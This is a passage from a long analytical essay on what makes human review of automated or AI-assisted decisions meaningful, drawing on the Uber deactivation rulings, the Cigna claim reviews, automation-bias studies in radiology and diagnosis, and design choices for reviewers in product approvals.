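The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this ruling for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber had said that its team in Kraków investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown these investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

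Uber described its procedure but did not explain how the employees influenced the decisions about these three drivers. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court considered Uber's undisputed statement about the interview enough to make actual human involvement plausible. Uber's message to him also described what he had supposedly done, while its messages to the other three drivers gave no specifics.

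Uber had to show that its Kraków team had done more than look at the files, and it failed to do so, although the court did not find that the team had ignored them. An organisation that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence from the individual case. Two signatures and a written protocol are not enough, even if the protocol is good.

The interview is imperfect evidence of meaningful review, though, because an employee can interview a driver and then do whatever the software recommends. Other employees might examine a month of trips in detail without calling the driver. A dated note explaining why they rejected an innocent explanation for a detour might have been better proof, but Uber produced no such note.

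The Ola ruling, issued the same day, is less informative about reviewers' work because the dispute was over access to information. Among other things, the drivers wanted to know how Ola calculated their fraud probability scores. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions but still granted most of what the drivers requested across the three linked cases. He criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person ultimately makes.

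According to TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls*, Uber replied that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers, deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. It is fair to limit the findings of fact to those cases, but the court's approach to evidence would apply equally to an aviation authority that claimed its doctors reviewed every refusal of a medical certificate.

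### A record fine for no review at all

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint by French drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

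Uber disputes this and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considered the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The regulator found that nobody had been involved, so it did not need to decide how much involvement would have been enough. The decision is therefore not the leading authority on token review, despite the size of the fine. Most other recent cases also did not decide how much involvement is enough. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scores and an August 2026 ruling by a Berlin court against a solar company's automated credit checks. It does not describe either as depending on the quality of a human check.

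The fine has a practical lesson about temporary measures. Suppose an aviation authority's software suspends Ines's medical certificate on Friday evening, and a doctor examines her file on Monday. The doctor may restore the certificate, but Ines has already missed a weekend's flying. Under the ICO's draft, Monday's review comes too late to make Friday's suspension a human decision. Immediate suspension may well be right if she could collapse in the cockpit, but the authority would then need a law that allows software to order it.

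### What 1.2 seconds can prove

An American dispute about health insurance shows that review time can be useful evidence. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. It compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, it passed the claim to a Cigna doctor to reject.

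Internal records obtained by the reporters indicated that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off on claims in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it dealt with common, low-cost procedures, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. The checks took place after treatment, so in Cigna's view nobody was denied care, although patients could still receive bills for several hundred dollars.

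A better defence is that if doctors at Cigna had carefully drawn up the list of diagnoses, they had already exercised their medical judgement, much as air traffic staff do when they set altitude limits for drones. The 1.2 seconds would then not matter, because nobody expected the doctor to make a fresh judgement about each claim. But according to the patients who sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, under their insurance plans a medical director was to determine whether treatment was medically necessary.

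On 31 March 2025 the judge in that case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, dismissed some of the claims and let others go ahead. The ruling addressed whether the patients' allegations could support a claim, so it did not establish that the 1.2-second figure was correct or what any particular doctor had read.

The reasoning about time applies easily to safety approvals, although the case concerned claims for money and does not interpret Article 22. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors did not read the records. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a doctor studied a claim, because the doctor may have left it open on screen for 20 minutes without reading it.

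Averages can mislead as well. If a doctor spends five minutes on each of four difficult claims and no time on the other 996, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim, which doesn't show that four patients got a review and the rest got none. An investigator would therefore want the time spent on each case and a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

### Five conditions, and what happens when one is missing

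The regulators' criteria and the cases can be summarized as five conditions: authority, competence, information, time and actual assessment. Authority includes independence, because a reviewer who will be punished for using a power hardly has it. The law has no official list in this form, and the ICO describes its own criteria as non-exhaustive. But a review that lacks even one condition can fail completely, as Ines's case illustrates. Suppose the software proposes to refuse her medical certificate because of an abnormal heart trace, and someone at the authority must review the proposal.

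Human review counts as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision. Suppose a cardiologist spends an hour on the full file and sees that a loose electrode caused the abnormal trace. If she can add a comment but cannot stop the system from sending the refusal that night, she lacks that authority.

Meaningful review requires **competence**. An administrator might have the authority and time to overrule the software, and might read every page carefully, but if he cannot interpret a heart trace, he has no basis for disagreeing with the software.

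**Information.** The cardiologist now has the power to decide and plenty of time, but her screen shows only the risk score and a paragraph of explanation. The trace is in another system she cannot open.

**Time.** She has the power and the whole file, including 60 pages of medical history, but her next case appears after 90 seconds.

**Actual assessment.** For review to be meaningful, the reviewer must assess the decision herself. She hasn't done so if she has everything she needs and a free hour, but clicks "confirm" just because the software has been right all month.

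Ines receives the same wrong refusal in all five versions, and in four of them the authority could truthfully tell her that a cardiologist had reviewed her case. The last failure is the hardest to detect from outside, because the authority has provided everything the guidance requires and only the cardiologist knows that she did not use it.

Strengthening one condition rarely makes up for the lack of another. A second afternoon would not help the administrator read the trace. Organisations often respond to criticism by adding a second reviewer, but Uber already had two, and its problem was that it could not show what either had done.

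### Three product approvals

Article 22 does not normally cover product approvals, so the five conditions are only an analogy for them and not a binding test. The conditions can still help determine whether a named person decided anything, which device and aviation law often leave unclear.

Signe, a hypothetical engineer at an aviation authority, must decide whether to approve a new fuel valve. An AI has summarized the 3,000-page file in 12 pages. She has the power to refuse approval, 20 years' experience with fuel systems and a free week. She spends two days on the summary, corrects a calculation and discusses the result with a colleague. The summary omits a test, recorded on page 1,870 of the file, in which the valve stuck at minus 40 degrees.

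Signe's review fails for lack of information. She worked hard, but she assessed only the summary, and nobody has assessed the valve. If she could have opened the full file and chose not to, the more accurate explanation is that she never actually assessed the application. In either case, she could have caught an error in the 12 pages, but the error that mattered was not in them.

Amara reviews a glucose sensor for a notified body, also with the help of AI. Before she reads the AI's draft, she works out from the device's risk analysis that approval depends mainly on four points, including how accurate the sensor is when blood sugar is dangerously low. She reads all 240 pages of the original evidence on those points. She notices that 11 patients are missing from one set of results and asks the manufacturer why. She also opens several sections in which the AI found nothing of interest, and rejects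 one of the AI's conclusions.

If she also has the power to refuse the certificate, her review meets all five conditions. Her question about the 11 patients is good evidence of this because it came from the source data, much as the interview was evidence in the Uber case. The question would be weaker evidence if AI had drafted it. The main risk is in how she chose the four points. If she had let the AI choose them, she might have checked them thoroughly and still missed a hazard that the AI had overlooked.

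The certificate could be unlawful even if her review was meaningful, because Annex VII of the device regulation requires qualified people to carry out every part of the assessment. If only software examined the other 2,760 pages, the notified body would have to explain how people had carried out that part. Device law is in this respect more demanding than the test for meaningful review, which was designed to protect individuals from automated decisions.

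Robert, a manager, signs 40 medical device certificates in an hour, or one every 90 seconds. That is 75 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim, but nobody can examine the evidence for a device in that time. If AI assessed the 40 devices and Robert is the only person who approved them, his review is only a formality.

However, the 90 seconds are damning only if he was supposed to make the decisions himself. If qualified colleagues had already assessed the devices, and others had made and documented the decisions, his signature would only confirm that the right colleagues had approved each file, which device law allows.

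### Must a reviewer redo the whole assessment?

None of the regulators requires a person to repeat all the software's work. If they did, AI would save no time, and few approvers would use it. In the Article 29 Working Party's example, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews what is in effect the software's recommendation and "takes account of other factors" before deciding. The ICO gives the example of a manager who warns an employee for lateness after reviewing data from an automatic clocking-in system, without having to time arrivals personally.

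But the same guidelines require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, which summarizes the draft version, refers to a "thorough assessment" of them. The data might be a page of clocking-in times and a doctor's note for a late employee, but could run to hundreds of thousands of pages for an airliner, and no single person has ever read that many for any approval.

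"Relevant" evidence is sensibly read as evidence that could change the outcome. A reviewer has to examine that evidence and be able to reach a different conclusion based on it. They can rely on the software to add up a column of figures if they have reason to trust it. Amara's approach meets this standard and Signe's does not, although Signe may have spent longer on the case.

Nobody can be certain which pages are relevant without reading them. The sticking valve was on a page that the AI had classified as unimportant. Reading some of the material that the software set aside reduces the risk of missing such a problem but does not remove it, and an approver that cannot tolerate the remaining risk will need people to read more of the file.

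Some systems are also too complex for a reviewer to follow, but the reviewer can still intervene meaningfully if they can judge the case independently. Several organisations were more pessimistic, telling the Dutch authority that meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. But a cardiologist can read Ines's heart trace without knowing how the software weighed it, just as she could check a colleague's diagnosis without knowing how the colleague's brain works.

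The organisations are right about cases where the conclusion comes only from the software. Suppose it predicts from 4,000 variables that a valve will fail within ten years, and no engineer can find a physical reason. An engineer can decide whether to trust the software based on its track record, but cannot review the prediction itself. The ICO's requirement that reviewers understand the system's logic would be hard to meet here, even though the prediction might be correct and worth acting on.

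### The reviewer who almost always agrees

A high rate of agreement between reviewer and software raises suspicion, especially after *SCHUFA*, in which a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases, but it can also mean that the software is usually right. If software is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer will overrule it ten times and agree with it 99% of the time. A reviewer who approves everything unread will agree 100% of the time, only one percentage point more, but will let through all ten errors.

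A better test is what happens in the cases the software gets wrong. If a reviewer confirmed 10,000 refusals without changing any, and appeals later overturned 200 of them, the review very probably had no effect. A reviewer who changed only 30 of 10,000 results, and whose notes explain why, has a strong case that the review was meaningful. Wrongful approvals don't lead to appeals like these, so the approver has to look for them deliberately.

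Setting a minimum rate at which staff must disagree with the software would be a mistake. If managers expected staff to overrule 5% of results and the software was wrong in 1%, staff would have to reverse many correct decisions to meet the target. In safety work, that would mean approving some dangerous products.

Suppose a lender's staff examined every file carefully and nearly always reached the same result as the score. The lender would probably not be drawing strongly on the score in the *SCHUFA* sense if its staff had reached their conclusions from the evidence and would have refused the loan even without the score. But a court can't observe either condition directly, and would have to infer both from the sort of evidence Uber failed to produce.

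## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

A reviewer's value depends on the cases the software gets wrong, and experimenters have deliberately created such cases, mostly for doctors. The doctors corrected between about 20% and 75% of the machine's errors, and most of the figures are below 50%.

### How automation bias works

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. Signe, the engineer who overlooked a sticking fuel valve because the AI's summary left out the test, made an error of omission. She would have made an error of commission if the summary had wrongly listed the valve as passing and she had believed it over the test report.

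Omissions are the greater danger in approvals, because a missing page gives the reviewer nothing to look up.

People are more prone to automation bias when they have a heavy workload, a complex task or little time, and when they trust the system. Trust is difficult to deal with because people come to trust software that works well. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues on errors in aviation. They argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have.

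Effort also affects how often people correct a machine's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when the output is harder to verify independently. Reviewers are therefore likely to defer more when a file runs to 3,000 pages.

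A reviewer who reads the evidence before seeing the machine's answer can compare that answer with their own conclusion, while one who sees the answer first may only look for evidence that supports it. But the order may matter less than this suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion in a 2026 trial, and that doctors did better with either than with conventional resources. Reviewers who form their own view first may also abandon it once they see the machine's answer.

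### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the machine's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

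The experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases. An approver would not keep a tool with that error rate. It is hard to tell which way the high error rate affected the result, but frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so they might have missed even more if errors had been rare.

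A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 compared how well readers detected cancer on mammograms with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The test set included 14 cases of cancer that the tool missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

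The tool misled readers mainly when it missed a cancer. When it marked something suspicious in a healthy patient, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI and only 21% without it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer and shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but only by a few percent, much less than the drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and still accepted that nothing was there.

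This was a pilot study with few readers, who always used the AI in the second round. Still, it tested a real product and measured the type of error that matters most in a safety approval.

Doctors do better on some tasks. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and apparently rejected it in the rest. A doctor can check a heart trace quickly, and a wrong diagnosis is visible on the printout. Even so, patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases.

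### Faulty advice from language models

Language models give reasons for their answers, and researchers have begun to test whether this makes errors easier to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

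Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average across all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

The training evidently did not protect these doctors, although this trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors in which warnings about the AI's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points, so how much doctors defer to the AI can change.

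An obvious remedy is for the AI to cite sources that a reviewer can look up. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with the AI.

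In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor recorded the right answer before seeing a wrong one from the AI. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

That result should worry anyone who plans to make AI summaries safe by adding page references. If Signe reads in the AI summary that the valve passed its tests, the citation might point to page 900, which reports that the valve passed a test at room temperature. That citation is real and seems to support the claim, so it will make her more confident, even though page 1,870 reports that the valve failed its cold test.

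Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. These made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of doctors who did not, which is some evidence that the doctors did not simply paste in its assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show how many the doctors would have caught.

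### Overseers who don't follow the machine

Not everyone trusts machines too much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, while others received advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

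The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They had tended to favour women without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic AI.

Yet participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more money by always following the advice. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

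The participants' disagreements with the AI had little to do with whether its advice was fair, and they often overrode it to suit their own preferences. If officials rejected 45% of an AI's recommendations, an authority could easily mistake that for vigorous independent review. In interviews, professionals also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which recalls the pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers.

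The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, and discrimination in a single pair of applicants is harder to see than a crack in an image. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the results that organisations need to monitor outcomes across many decisions and not rely on individual overseers alone.

### Losing the skill to disagree

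To catch what the AI misses, a reviewer has to be able to find it without the AI. Regular use of AI may weaken that ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before they began using the tool and in 22.4% afterwards.

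Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that experienced doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or large. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

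The study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy reassuring because they suggest that doctors learn from the tool over time.

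Some evidence suggests that relying on AI tools erodes reviewers' skills, but it is far from conclusive. The general argument is older than the tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates it as the "irony of automation", in which people intervene less often as a system gets more capable and are less prepared for the rare cases that need them. For example, an approver whose staff stopped reading test reports in 2027 might discover in 2032 that few of them could still do it well.

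### From scans to certification files

These experiments involved mammograms, short written cases and job applicants. A certification file differs from these in several ways, but only some of the differences make errors harder to catch.

Amara had days to review a glucose sensor, whereas a radiologist has half a minute to review an image. She could write to the manufacturer about 11 missing patients, consult a colleague and return to a page that bothered her. Device approval also involves at least two sets of people. These conditions should raise the share of errors that people catch, provided they use the time to read the evidence and don't all rely on the same summary.

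Other differences suggest that reviewers will catch fewer mistakes in a safety file than doctors do in medical tests. A doctor who ignores the AI's marks on a mammogram can still see the whole image on one screen, but the reviewer of a 3,000-page file may never open the page with the defect. Verifying a claim in an airliner's file is also much harder than checking a heart trace, and people defer more when verification is hard.

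Serious defects are also rare. Suppose that one application in 20 has a serious defect, and that the AI misses 5% of these and raises no false alarms. Out of 20,000 applications, it would correctly pass 19,000 and wrongly pass 50. A reviewer of the passed files would encounter a missed defect about once in every 380 files, or once every seven years at one file a week. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of cases.

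The percentages from medicine are therefore a poor forecast of how many errors Amara or Signe would catch. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, because it appeared in different tasks and at every level of experience. An approver that wants a number will have to measure its own reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

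### Fifty missed defects

Suppose 1,000 applications each have a serious defect. The AI catches 950 and misses 50. A person then reviews every file. We assume for now that they accept all of the AI's correct warnings.

| Reviewer | Catches of the AI's 50 misses | Defective products approved | All defects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| Defers to the AI, catches 20% | 10 | 40 | 96% |
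| Works independently, catches 80% | 40 | 10 | 99% |

The independent reviewer lets through a quarter as many defective products as the one who defers. But if a manager scored both on all 1,000 files, they would get 99% and 96%, and both would look excellent, because the AI's warnings were correct in 950 files and the reviewer could make a difference in only the other 50.

The two catch rates in the example are plausible. If the Nottingham readers' results applied here, people would catch about 36 of the 50 when working alone and about 20 when using the AI.

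Human review should be measured by the share of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches, rather than by the reviewer's average accuracy. If the AI misses a fraction *m* of the defects and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those misses, the fraction of defects that gets through is *m* × (1 − *c*).

A reviewer who catches more defects when working alone may catch fewer of the ones an AI misses. Suppose Petra, working alone, catches 90% of all serious defects, and Jonas only 70%. Petra learned her job from the same past cases as the AI and tends to overlook the same things, so she misses 35 of the 50 defects that the AI missed. Jonas's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so he misses his usual 30%, or 15 of the 50.

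People are likely to miss some of the same defects as software, because those that are hard for software to find are often hard for people too. In the dermatology study, before doctors saw the AI's answer, they were right in 73% of the decisions where the AI was right, but in only 52% of the 92 where it was wrong (calculated from the study's counts). They could not yet have deferred to the AI, so the difference must come from the cases themselves. After they saw its answer, their accuracy in those 92 decisions fell to 34%.

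Shared difficulty and deference therefore add up. Neither would be visible in the headline result, which was that doctors did much better with AI.

Two people can also share errors, as Halden's assessor and final reviewer did by relying on the same tool. The second person will then almost never catch a defect that the tool misses, and adding a third person who uses the same tool would not help.

### Can a person make a better machine worse?

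A real reviewer can also dismiss correct warnings, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose the independent reviewer, who catches 40 of the AI's 50 misses, wrongly overrules 5% of its 950 correct warnings. About 48 more defective products then get through, in addition to the 10 that both the AI and the reviewer missed. The total is about 58, compared with 50 for the AI alone. This reviewer reduces the number of defective products that get through only if they dismiss fewer than about 4% of the correct warnings.

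The standard evidence for this objection is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small.

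The results varied widely around the average, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. For example, people were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

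If so, human review will become less useful for raising average accuracy as AI improves. Later trials are consistent with this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with AI again failed to beat the AI alone. In the dermatology study's counts, too, the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had seen its answers.

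The models in the older trials are well behind the best current ones, so the AI's advantage on such tasks has probably grown. But a written case gives the AI everything it needs in a few paragraphs, while an approver's AI has to work from a file that the applicant assembled. Its average accuracy on test cases also doesn't show how it will perform on a novel design.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) replied to the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed its 74 papers and found that only ten included experiments in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. The typical participant had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. People can hardly learn when to distrust a machine under those conditions.

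People and AI together tended to do better when participants received this feedback, especially if the AI also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, they performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

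This is a good reason not to treat the discouraging average as fixed, but it is less reassuring for approvers than for doctors. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from noisy or delayed feedback, and an engineer who wrongly approves a valve may learn of the mistake six years later, after an accident, or never.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks the evidence undermines rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but mostly they cannot. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person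 will supposedly catch its mistakes, then blame that person when they don't.

The promise of human review can lead an authority to replace a better process with a worse one. Suppose an authority's staff used to miss 30 of every 1,000 serious defects. The authority would not have accepted a tool that misses 50, but it adopts one because an official will review every file. If the official defers to the tool and catches only 20% of its misses, 40 defects get through, compared with 30 before.

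Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual overseer, the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Critics of Green's first claim can point to cases where oversight worked. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child-welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from their autonomous cars in time. But in its authors' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations. The authors want the law to require tests of human oversight, which would keep the duty of oversight and make organisations prove that it works. Green's demand for evidence would have much the same result.

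Another reply is that a weak check is still better than none, since the deferring official did stop ten defective products. This argument holds only if the authority would have used the tool even without the oversight rule, rather than keeping its old process. Much of the disagreement with Green therefore depends on what the approver would have done without the rule, which is difficult to establish afterwards.

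His criticism applies less directly to medical device law, because Annex VII predates such tools and legislators did not write it to make them acceptable. But a notified body could still use it that way, by telling manufacturers and patients that its AI is safe because an employee signs every certificate. In a paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor made a similar point about automated decisions in general, warning that adding a person does not inherently lead to better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system (EDPS, 2025).

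Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. This is partly a matter of money. An approver that bought the AI to save time has an obvious reason not to give reviewers more time.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Even if an AI made fewer mistakes than any reviewer, there would be other reasons to involve a person.

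One reason to require human review is that an official, unlike a program, can be held accountable for a decision. But it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who had no real chance of finding the defect, and the threat of blame would not help them find it. An authority could hold whoever chose the AI and set the reviewers' workload responsible, which might improve safety more than adding another signature to each file.

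People may also be better at unusual cases, such as Northline's plan if it involved a second crew. This is a reason to send unusual applications to people, not to have them skim every routine one. But whether people are better at these cases needs testing. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals said that they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but in the experiment they earned no more when they chose how to combine AI advice with their own judgement than when they worked without AI.

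The applicant's right to be heard is a separate matter. Northline may be entitled to explain its plan to someone who can change the decision, and this has value even if the answer is still no. An official can give Northline a proper hearing after reading the refusal, Northline's reply and the few pages in dispute, without searching the whole file for errors. The authority should not count that conversation as a check on anything they did not discuss.

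## How can a review step be designed and tested?

A reviewer may catch few errors because of how the approving organization set up the review. For example, an engineer may see the software's answer before the evidence, or get a 12-page summary and no time to open the file. The organization can change these conditions, then plant known errors among the reviewer's cases to test whether the changes work.

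### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change what happens. They need "epistemic access", or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it. They need self-control, including the ability to stay focused on the task. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

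These conditions overlap with the regulators' criteria for meaningful review. Authority is much the same as causal power, while competence, information and time contribute to epistemic access. Regulators say less about self-control and intentions, but exhaustion after a night shift may impair self-control even in a cardiologist with full authority, the whole file and a free hour.

Organisations often take such conditions for granted. In its September 2025 report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) rejected 12 common assumptions. Two are that the technology will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three others are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

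The other seven assumptions are about how people and software work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a system with a supervisor isn't making automated decisions, and that people and machines do better as a team. They also assume that supervisors have the authority and the practical means to overrule the software, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

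A review step can fail for several reasons at once, as it did in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had too many cases and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

### Seven design choices

The approver can have reviewers record their own view before they see the software's answer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a reviewer who reads the software's answer first is no longer independent of it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance, although the doctors in Everett's trial benefited from AI whether they saw its answer before or after making their own decision.

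A recommendation can influence reviewers' decisions without showing up in accuracy figures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared software that recommends an answer with software that helps people weigh hypotheses. People did about equally well with both, but recommendations lowered their threshold for saying yes. Experts were better at telling the cases apart, but their threshold shifted too.

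Deciding first takes time, and Sterz and colleagues note that people like systems less when they require it. Nobody can assess 2,000 pages alone and then again with the AI, so the method is practical only for the few questions that the approval depends on. Amara used it this way when she chose four points from the glucose sensor's risk analysis.

Each finding in the AI's report should also link to its source page. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link can turn a long search into a one-minute check, although a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did in the dermatology study. Links don't reveal pages that the AI left out, so the software should also list the sections from which it took nothing. This list takes almost no effort to produce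 and shows the reviewer where else to look.

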